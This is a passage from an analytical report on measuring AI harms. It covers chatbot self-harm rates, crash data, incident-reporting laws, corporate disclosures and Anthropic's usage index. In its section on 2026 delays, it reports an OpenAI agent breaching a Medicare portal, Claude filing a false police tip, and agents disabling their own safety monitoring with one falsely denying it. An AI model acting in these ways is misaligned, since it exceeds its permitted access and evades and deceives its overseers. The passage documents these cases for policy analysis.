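Exposure rose and the harm rate fell to roughly 0.56 of its earlier level, so the case counts as mitigating. On these figures, each conversation was less likely to be harmful, but the number of harmful conversations still rose by 1.6 million. A reader who saw only the second row would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to suicidal users.

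The researchers then tested how firm this was by running a simulation with many possible values, assuming that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. With these inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The method treats disagreement between draws as ignorance. It subtracts the 14 from the 82, divides the difference, about 68%, among the categories and calls the rest unclassifiable. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

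### Where the falling rate comes from

The calculation has a weakness that the percentages don't reveal. The researchers obtained the harm by multiplying exposure by the undesired share. To get the harm rate they divided the harm by exposure again, which leaves the undesired share they started with:

harm rate = (exposure × undesired share) ÷ exposure = undesired share

The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore just OpenAI's published improvement, averaged over the year. The user numbers, the American share and the 0.15% determine the number of conversations but contribute almost nothing to the conclusion that conversations became safer. They affect that conclusion only because 2025 had more conversations in its later months, when the undesired share was lower.

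The simulation handles this badly because it draws harm and exposure independently. If the researchers overestimated the number of relevant conversations by half in both years, they also overestimated the harm by half, and the harm rate doesn't change. An error in OpenAI's test results would change that rate directly. So the 58.6% depends mostly on the uncertainty factors the researchers chose for the harm estimates, and they describe those factors as rough.

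There are several reasons to be cautious about the test results. OpenAI ran the tests on "challenging" conversations about self-harm, so the rate of undesired responses in ordinary ones may have been below 60% even in 2024. It published some results only as graphs or relative changes, and none for models before GPT-4o, so the figure for early 2024 is a guess. The models also tend to do worse in very long conversations, and several of the known deaths followed conversations of that kind. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over those deaths, so it had an interest in showing progress.

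The researchers also applied OpenAI's results to every other company's chatbot, but this matters less than one might expect. Suppose that other chatbots had a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 and didn't improve at all. The overall harm rate would then have been about 42% instead of 33%, still well below 60%. The conclusion that the harm rate fell is therefore hard to overturn if OpenAI's figures for its own product are right, though the calculation can't show whether they are.

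Comparing whole years also hides changes within a year. In January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million users gives 51,000 conversations a week, of which 60%, or about 31,000, were undesired. In December 2025 there were about 365,000 conversations a week, but only 8%, or about 29,000, were undesired. On the researchers' own inputs, the weekly number of undesired conversations climbed steeply until the summer of 2025 and fell back to about where it began by the end of the year. The claim that harm is increasing is therefore true of the annual totals but not of the last five months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a rise and a reversal within one period.

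The exercise is still useful because it replaces a count of 77 news items with an explicit chain of assumptions, so anyone can see which assumption the result most depends on. An independent laboratory could confirm or refute the result by running the same test conversations on the old and new models.

### Crimes without a denominator

Booth's analysis for TIME found that reports of malicious AI use, mainly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. This increase alone does not show whether scammers are becoming more successful or just more numerous. Mengesha and colleagues tried twice to answer this kind of question and both times declined to give an answer.

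Their first attempt concerned AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. The best source was Verizon's annual breach report, which pools data from investigators, police and insurers. Breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The large-firm figure probably fell because different organisations contributed data. In both years, Verizon didn't know the victim's size in about 70% of breaches. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

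The data for the denominator were worse. To calculate a harm rate, the researchers needed the total number of attacks, including failed ones. But about nine in ten of the incidents Verizon recorded at large financial firms were successful breaches. Attackers are unlikely to succeed that often, so firms probably deal with failed attacks themselves and don't report them.

The result was the same for investment scams that use deepfakes (AI-made video, images or voices of real people). The AI Incident Database had 21 matching records for 2025, which together represented between 23 and 970,166 victims. The FBI's complaint centre had better data, with about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and the FBI had published no earlier figure to compare with this. Older research suggests that fewer than one in twenty victims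 of consumer fraud complain to an official body or a Better Business Bureau. That share could be falling if AI-made scams are so convincing that some victims never realise they were defrauded.

Nobody knows how many Americans see a deepfake scam and scroll past it. The number of adults who use the internet is easy to find, but it has hardly changed since 2023, so dividing complaints by it would only reproduce the trend in complaints. The researchers suspected that attempts were growing faster than losses, which would mean that people were getting better at spotting the scams, but they rightly didn't classify the case on that suspicion.

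Criminals have reason to conceal their attempts, but the denominator can also be missing when the users are public bodies. The researchers also couldn't classify wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, because no one systematically counts how often American state and local police run facial-recognition searches.

### Crashes per mile

For self-driving cars, there are enough data to estimate whether risk rose with the count. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The rule defines in advance which crashes involve AI, and reporting doesn't depend on a journalist's interest. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that driverless mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.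 Their method put the probability of "mitigating" at 91%, much higher than in the self-harm case, mainly because they trusted the crash counts to within 10%.

In September 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It calculated that they had been in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Those numbers imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, or roughly 0.7 per million miles, while human drivers would have had about 1,025, or roughly 3.8 per million miles.

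Waymo produced this comparison itself and chose the human benchmark, but the crash reports are public, so outsiders can make their own comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police. Counting every bump would make human drivers look safer than they are, because people usually don't report minor scrapes, while a driverless car records everything.

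In Austin, one of the four cities, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The Austin figure may depend on very few crashes, because 1.28 crashes per million miles over 50 million miles is only about 64 crashes across all four cities. Still, the company's overall average would have hidden this result, and a regulator in Texas would want to know about it.

Even crash data have some of the problems of the incident trackers. Waymo (2025) notes in its data releases that the reporting rule changed in the middle of 2025. If the new rule leaves out crashes that the old one covered, part of the fall from 9.4 to 5.4 is a fall in reporting. Other rates are not comparable because they come from different periods and sets of cars and count different kinds of crashes. The rate is 5.4 per million miles for crashes reportable to the federal regulator, 1.28 for crashes reportable to the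 police and 0.7 for crashes with injuries. Plotting these three rates as a trend would falsely suggest a large improvement in safety.

Most other uses of AI have no unit of exposure as convenient as the mile. One chatbot conversation may have two messages and another several thousand, so even a complete count of conversations would be a crude measure. AI companies' usage records come closest to measuring exposure, but outsiders see only what the companies publish. The human baseline is also missing. Researchers could compare Waymo with 222 billion miles of ordinary driving, but nobody has a similar record of what happens when suicidal people turn to a friend or a search engine instead of a chatbot.

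## Disclosure: what is known only if a company reports it

Driverless cars have usable crash rates because American regulators make companies report crashes. Few other AI systems are subject to such a rule, and the company that built or runs a system may be the only one that knows something went wrong. Lack of disclosure is therefore a separate problem from lack of news coverage, since hiring more reporters doesn't help when nobody outside the company knows what happened.

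In July 2026, a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders received a false tip from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. The police marked it as spam. They had the tip in their files but could not tell from it that an AI company was responsible, and they learned this about two months later.

### Who has to report what

Four legal duties come closest to covering events like this, two in the EU and two in American states. Three of them formally apply in December 2026, but almost nothing falls under one of those three yet.

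| Duty | In force in December 2026? | Who reports | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Formally since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, within 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure) | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports |
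| California, SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | Reports exempt from public-records law |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Developers above the same computing threshold | A new state office, within 72 hours | Reports exempt; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |

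An amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026 left Article 73 in an odd position. The reporting duty kept its original date, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* records. But the amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It also postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. The reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, so it can hardly work before those rules apply. The December 2027 date covers AI used in hiring, credit assessment and policing, so an observatory should not expect many Article 73 reports about these uses before 2028.

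Both EU articles use the same definition of a serious incident, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in part in draft guidance. It is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

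California's triggers are much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four "critical safety incidents":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.
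3. The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states also apply the computing threshold, so a developer need not report an incident with a model trained with less computing power, however capable the model is.

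None of these triggers covers slow harms. A publisher that loses its readers to AI summaries has suffered no injury in California's sense, and neither has a graduate who can't find a first job or a teenager who talks to a chatbot instead of friends. The EU's clause on fundamental rights is the widest, and a hiring system that rejected women could well come under it. But the provider still has to identify an incident or a malfunction, and much of the worry about slow changes is about systems that aren't malfunctioning, such as one that reliably does the work of junior staff.

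### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their own models' misbehaviour in 2026. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic described the Philadelphia tip on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

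The middle column gives the latest date by which each company must have detected the event, since it had by then told someone.

| Event | Happened | Company knew by | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | June | September, when it told the government | November |
| Claude submits false tip to Philadelphia police site | July | About two months later | 9 October |
| Most of OpenAI's 19 published cases | May or June | 16 October | 16 October |

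Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The law probably would not have made either company report faster. Neither event seems to meet any of California's four triggers. Even if one had, California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes three months to notice a breach and reports it the next morning has complied. The EU's limits also start when the provider or the customer using the system becomes aware of the incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. Neither set of rules limits how long a company can take to find an incident, and a developer that searches its logs less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

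Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October come closer to requiring a report. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. This resembles California's fourth kind of incident, but the law also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. Whether the state hears about the event therefore depends on the developer's judgment. Because the reports are exempt from public-records law, outsiders can't request them to check how a developer judged such a case.

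The delays also distort any trend drawn from company disclosures. If incidents take two or three months to be disclosed, the latest quarter will look safer than it was. OpenAI's cases may cluster in May and June because its agents behaved worse then, or because its staff searched those months most thoroughly. Epidemiologists correct for late reports by using past delays to estimate how many recent cases have yet to be reported. Doing the same for AI incidents would require a few hundred cases with exact dates for the event, its detection and its publication.

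### What companies tell their investors

American securities law provides a much larger but different test of disclosure. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these descriptions covered the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems later caused.

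They took 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, after removing hazards and merging duplicates. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. The researchers then checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing.

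Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already mentioned that type of risk in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet mentioned no matching risk in its filing before the incident or the one after.

Half of the incidents were like the Turkish one. The share depended heavily on the kind of harm:

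| Kind of harm | Matched incidents | Risk type in neither filing |
|---|---|---|
| System failures (errors, false output, security flaws) | 796 | 33% |
| Damage to the information ecosystem | 65 | 100% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 64 | 97% |
| Concentration of power | 40 | 95% |
| All kinds | 1,901 | 50% |

The three kinds of harm listed just above the total most closely match the two slow changes, and their figures have barely changed. Companies left out the risk type in 99% of these incidents before 2024 and in 96% since. For all incidents, the share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

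Chance doesn't explain the gap. In the real data, 1% of these social harms had a matching earlier disclosure, compared with about 29% when Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. Their explanation is that a person whose privacy a company violates can sue it, which costs investors money, whereas damage to public information rarely gives any individual a claim. This fits the pattern well, but they observed filings, not costs, so they can't rule out that some of these harms were expensive and companies still left them out of their filings.

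The 50% is the share of incidents whose general type of risk companies didn't mention, not the share they concealed. Leaving a risk out may be lawful if it doesn't matter to investors. The figure also depends on how finely the risks are divided. It drops to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26% if a mention of any AI harm counts as a match. Companies reported actual incidents far less often than they mentioned the type of risk, disclosing 33 of the 1,901, or 1.7%.

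The improvement since 2022 is also somewhat suspect, because companies may simply have added a standard paragraph about AI. Something similar happened with cybersecurity warnings, which were associated with later breaches until the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began including them whatever their exposure. For the 845 AI incidents whose risk type appeared in a company's disclosures both before and after the incident, companies left the passage unchanged 45% of the time and made only unspecific changes another 44%.

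The sample also covers only SEC-registered companies, and three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved none. OpenAI, which is outside the sample, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. All the incidents come from the public trackers, so the study can't detect a harm that was neither covered in the news nor disclosed by a company.

### Why companies don't know, or don't say

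Some obstacles arise before anyone decides whether to publish. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' remarks with a review of 87 papers.

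A developer often doesn't know how its customers use a model unless they report back, and the customers can't inspect the model. Employees use AI tools on personal accounts that their employers can't see. Once a developer releases a model's weights publicly, its use is even harder to track. Activity logs could fill some of these gaps, but they may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing them.

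Other obstacles concern incentives. Participants complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said that much of the relevant information is proprietary. The papers also cite legal exposure and competitive pressure. Even willing companies are unsure how to report, because there is no central body to report to and no agreement on whether a model's bad behaviour should be reported through the same channel as an ordinary security flaw.

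Rao and colleagues also list recording large-scale harms in incident logs as an unsolved problem. Their report catalogues what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how often each obstacle prevents a disclosure. It also leaves out economic trends and other society-wide indicators, so a company could solve every problem in it and still have no information about the labour market to report.

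### The case for requiring reports

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that it has worked where the rule was simple. The American rule on driverless crashes has a trigger that anyone can check, and the reports are public. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. By contrast, the fourth trigger in California's law requires a judgment about catastrophic risk, and the reports are confidential.

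Confidentiality partly addresses a legitimate concern that companies will avoid writing down anything a claimant could use against them. The EU has instead tried to reassure companies. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may make companies less wary of the regulator, but it doesn't stop a victim from suing over the facts in the report. Secrecy protects companies better, but the public learns less. One compromise would be to publish dates, the kind of system and the effects, while keeping technical details and names confidential. New York's annual summary partly does this, but anonymised totals would not let a researcher merge its cases with those of another tracker or remove duplicates.

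Duplicates matter because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the EU's two kinds of report go to different bodies and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The problem is a little less severe because the Commission will, in principle, eventually hold both sets. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify it of every serious incident, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. But some cases are reported elsewhere. For example, if an AI component in a medical device kills a patient, the death is reported through the system for medical devices, because Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights for those devices.

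Critics of the current laws can fairly say that in 2026 the public learned more from voluntary disclosures than from any statute. OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's accounts went well beyond what California's triggers appear to require. The companies deserve credit for this, but voluntary disclosure is a weak basis for an observatory. A company can stop publishing whenever the publicity becomes too damaging. The resulting fall in reported incidents would look like progress, and a company that never published any would look safer than those that did.

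A better incident rule would fix much of this for sudden events. For example, it could require a company to report every time an AI agent enters an outside system without permission, regardless of the damage, and to state when it happened and when staff noticed. No reporting trigger is likely to be enough for slow harms, because they produce no single event. Detecting them would require a law that makes companies report the same figures at regular intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

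## Usage: what AI companies' own records show

Some AI companies publish regular figures on how people use their products, though they choose which figures to publish. The Anthropic Economic Index is probably the most detailed series, with six editions since February 2025. The latest came out on 26 June 2026, and by mid-November Anthropic had not updated the index's dashboard since.

### How Anthropic makes the index

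Each edition starts with a sample. The January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), used a million conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, the company's chat site, and a million records from the API, which businesses and programmers use to connect Claude to their own software. All the data came from 13 to 20 November 2025.

This sample misses some of Claude's users. The chat half covers only individual plans (Free, Pro and Max), so it leaves out anyone who uses Claude through an employer's account. The API half covers only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it leaves out businesses that reach Claude through another company's cloud service.

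Anthropic's staff use a tool, first named Clio and now Anthropic Insights, to study conversations without reading them. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions, such as "what task is the user working on?" According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the tool then counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar answers to open-ended questions into clusters, and Claude writes a name and a description for each cluster. The tool drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and researchers get only the descriptions and the counts.

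For the index, Claude also matches conversations to O*NET, the US government's list of work tasks. The most common match in November 2025 was "modifying software to correct errors", accounting for 6% of Claude.ai conversations. Matching lets economists compare usage with official data on wages and employment, but it hides large differences within a task. As Appel and colleagues point out, "debugging" can mean fixing one small error or reworking an entire codebase.

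The sorting by topic seems fairly reliable. *Clio* (2024) reports that the tool recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on artificial conversations whose topics were known. In a manual check of real clusters, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. But these results apply only to topics, and Anthropic warns researchers not to cite them for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, because the original paper did not validate the tool for those questions.

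### Automation, augmentation and the five "primitives"

Claude sorts conversations into five types of interaction, which Anthropic combines into two groups. Automation includes *directive* use, where someone hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and *feedback loops*, where the person has Claude do a task and comments on the results as needed. Augmentation includes *learning* (asking for information or an explanation), *task iteration* (working through a task together) and *validation* (asking for feedback on one's own work). About 3% of conversations fit none of these types.

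The boundary between automation and augmentation is blurry. Someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual is in a feedback loop, which counts as automation. With a few more suggestions, the same conversation could become task iteration, a form of augmentation. The "learning" category is an even worse guide to whether AI replaces anyone's work. If a shop owner asks Claude to explain a tax rule instead of paying an accountant for an hour, the conversation counts as augmentation even though the accountant has lost the fee.

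In January 2026, Appel and colleagues added five "economic primitives", simple measures of how people use Claude. Claude estimates these too, by answering questions about each conversation. The averages below are for Claude.ai in November 2025.

| Primitive | What Claude estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time a professional would need without AI | 3.1 hours |
| | Time the person needed with AI | 15.4 minutes |
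| Human and AI skills | Whether the person could have done the task alone | Yes in 88% of cases |
| Use case | Work, coursework or personal | 46%, 19% and 35% |
| AI autonomy | How much Claude decides, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 |
| Task success | Whether Claude completed the task | Yes in 67% of cases |

Autonomy differs from automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions to make.

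The 3.1 hours and the 15.4 minutes are both Claude's guesses, and the second leaves out any time the person spends checking or redoing the work afterwards, so their ratio doesn't show that Claude makes people twelve times as fast. The success rate is also Claude's judgment of its own work, based on the transcript alone, so if a user thanks Claude for a wrong answer and leaves, Claude may well record a success.

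The researchers checked Claude's answers against a human's, but only on a small set of chats that users had submitted as feedback, which gave staff permission to read them. People who send feedback may have unusually good or bad conversations. Appel and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the measures are "directionally accurate". That is enough for some comparisons. Claude rated 61% of software requests and 78% of requests about everyday personal matters as successful, and it is believable that the personal requests succeed more often even if both percentages are wrong.

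### What changed between editions

Anthropic has had to change its method often because the product kept changing. The four latest editions differ as follows:

| Edition | Data from | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | August 2025 | Figures for countries and US states, and for business use through the API |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | The five primitives, and a newer Claude model to label conversations |
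| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become a large share of the API sample |
| June 2026 | April and May 2026 | Continuous sampling, a label for what each conversation produced, and combined figures for chat and Cowork |

The split between automation and augmentation was the first series to become hard to compare across editions. In the September edition (Anthropic, 2025), automation on Claude.ai had overtaken augmentation, by 49% to 47%. Three months later augmentation was ahead again, by 52% to 45%. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features such as file creation and memory made people work more collaboratively. But between the two editions they had also replaced the model that labels the conversations, Sonnet 4, with Sonnet 4.5. They say that such a switch usually has modest effects, which is plausible, but the shares moved by only four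 or five percentage points, and a modest effect could account for part of that. Labelling the same November conversations with both models would show how much of the shift came from the change of model.

Seven-day samples are also a problem, because people's needs vary with the calendar. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations since November. This was partly because students in some countries were on winter break during the week sampled in February. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% over the same period, partly because many casual users had just signed up.

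Continuous sampling, which began with the June edition, largely solves the calendar problem. Anthropic now samples some conversations every day and can follow usage by the hour. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If the company had drawn one of its old samples that week, tax preparation would have looked like a fast-growing use of AI. The new method can't correct the earlier editions, and comparing one April with another will take a full year of data.

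The move from chat to agents distorted usage trends more, because it changed where the work appears. Computing tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, but much of programmers' work had moved to Claude Code, which shows up in the API data. A reader who saw only the Claude.ai figures might have wrongly thought programmers were losing interest in Claude.

Tasks are harder to count in the API records. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each as a separate task. The records don't link these requests, so an analyst can't reconstruct the job. One long programming session can therefore count for more than dozens of short requests from other businesses. The splitting may also partly explain why Claude rated only 49% of API tasks successful in November, compared with 67% on Claude.ai, because a single exchange from the middle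 of a job doesn't show how the job ended.

The June edition introduces another break in the series, because Anthropic now reports figures for "Claude conversations" instead of Claude.ai. These combine chat with Cowork, an agent for longer tasks outside programming. If documents become more common in this series, it may only mean that more people have started using Cowork.

Some figures can mislead even when the method stays the same. The share of occupations with AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks had risen from about 36% to 49% by January 2026. But the later figure is cumulative, counting every task that has appeared in any edition. It can't fall, even if people stop using Claude for half of those tasks, and it rose partly because more conversations were examined. It barely moved in the March edition, which is more informative because it means another million chats revealed few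 new kinds of work.

Projections from short trends have also proved unstable. In January, Appel and colleagues estimated that usage per person would be equal across US states in two to five years if the current pace continued. They warned that this estimate rested on three months of data. In the next edition, it rose to five to nine years.

### One blog post, two ways of working

The June edition gives an example of how much the product matters. People make similar requests for blog posts and articles in ordinary conversations and in Claude Code. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

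A blogger who switches from chat to Claude Code may go from augmentation to automation without publishing anything different. If enough people switch, the automation share for writing will rise even if the posts stay the same. The change in how people work is real and should matter to anyone worried about human influence. But the number of prompts is a poor measure of how much the human contributes, since one prompt can contain two pages of notes.

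The pattern extends beyond blogs. On the five-point autonomy scale, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. Claude Code users choose the most capable models far more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the same class of model.

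Agents are easier to measure in one way, because they leave records that don't depend on Claude's judgment. Claude Code automatically records whether a session added or deleted lines of code, but there is no similar record of whether legal advice was good. In a separate study, Anthropic compared Claude Code's records with Claude's labels and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions Claude had labelled as creating or modifying code.

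### From conversations to jobs

Task exposure had long been a theoretical estimate of what AI could do. Anthropic used the index to build a measure of *observed task exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that people already use Claude for. According to Anthropic, an occupation scores higher if AI could in theory do its tasks, if people make significant use of Claude for those tasks in their work, and if the tasks take up more of the job. The score also rises if more of the use is automated or goes through the API.

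Observed exposure is the better guide to what is happening now, because a task that AI could do but nobody gives it doesn't affect anyone's job yet. Its weakness is the extra weight for automation and API use. When programmers move from chat to Claude Code, their occupation's score can rise even if they use Claude for exactly the same tasks. Anthropic defends the weighting on the grounds that work moving to the API may signal that the jobs are about to change. That is a reasonable forecast, but it means that the measure combines an observation with a prediction. (Whether exposed occupations have actually lost jobs is a question for employment data.)

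In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying a random sample of its users. It linked their answers to as many as 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June, and excluded people with fewer than five. Computing jobs are heavily over-represented in the resulting sample of about 9,700, as are managers, who make up 23% of respondents compared with 7% of US employment. Only 12% of respondents are women.

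The index measures the tasks people bring to Claude and can't reliably show what jobs those people have. Managers make up almost a quarter of the respondents, but only 4% of sessions involve management tasks. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for other things. When a manager asks for help with a spreadsheet, the session counts toward some clerical or analytical job, so the index would make it look as if managers hardly use AI.

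The survey also asked people what share of their work AI could do "entirely on its own" today, in five bands from almost none to nearly all. Their answers were consistently higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the theoretical exposure. Anthropic says the answers exceeded observed exposure because nobody does every task on their occupation's list and because the survey mostly reaches people who use AI a lot. Some people were probably also thinking of what they do with other companies' products. The three measures ranked occupations in broadly the same way, so they are more trustworthy for comparing jobs than for putting a percentage on any one job.

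Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to handle a larger share of their tasks within a year. Those who delegated the most to AI were more likely to expect it to improve their pay, job security and chances of finding a job, as well as the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work.

This survey result can't show that delegating is good for people's careers. People who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more, and Anthropic says it can't rule this out entirely, although the pattern held after it accounted for how long people had been using Claude. The sample also excludes the people with most reason to be pessimistic, such as a translator who lost her clients to AI and cancelled her subscription.

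### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar studies of their own products. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), covers OpenAI's consumer accounts. *Working with AI*, by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), covers American users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot.

| | Anthropic, January 2026 edition | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
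| Data | A million chats and a million API records | About 1.1 million chats | 200,000 chats |
| Period | One week in November 2025 | May 2024 to June 2025 | January to September 2024 |
| Main distinction | Automation or augmentation | Asking, doing or expressing | What the person wants done, or what the AI does |

ChatGPT and Claude have very different users. In June 2025, about 27% of ChatGPT messages were for work, compared with 46% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while about a third of Claude.ai conversations involved computing tasks. Generalizing from Claude would therefore greatly overestimate how much AI use is programming. ChatGPT has far more users, so its use is closer to what most people do with AI, although the ChatGPT study, like OpenAI's Signals, leaves out business accounts.

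The two companies also define their categories differently. OpenAI's researchers classed 49% of messages as "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% as "doing" (requesting a finished output) and 11% as "expressing" (neither). "Doing" includes some use that Anthropic would class as augmentation rather than automation, such as requesting a draft and then improving it with ChatGPT for an hour.

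Microsoft's distinction between the user's goal and the AI's action may be the most useful of the three for thinking about jobs. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the chatbot acts as a trainer. In 40% of the conversations, the user's goals and the AI's actions had no work activity in common. A study that records only one of the two could easily attribute the effect to the wrong occupation. But Microsoft's data end in September 2024, before most people had used an agent.

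### What one company's records leave out

Each company's records cover only its own customers. If a million programmers moved from Claude to a competitor, Anthropic's data would show a fall in AI-assisted programming even if the total had not changed. Pooling all the companies' records would only partly fix this, because the records would still leave out people who use no AI, who are the natural comparison group for any claim about its effects.

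The records also end when the session does, so they don't show whether a client signed the contract that Claude drafted. The tasks people use Claude for most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most, either. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 207,049 sessions by researchers, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Data analysis took up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, but the scientists surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important.

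Displacement is the hardest effect to measure because it depends on what people would have done without AI. In the June edition, more than 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, and much of that writing was fan fiction and poetry. Hardly anyone who asks Claude for fan fiction would otherwise have hired a novelist. Claude estimated that people could have done 88% of tasks themselves, but this doesn't show that they would have, since someone who can write a market report may not have the time or wish to. To find out whether AI displaced work, researchers need data on the accountants and copywriters whom people stopped paying, which AI companies don't have.

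### Letting outsiders ask the questions

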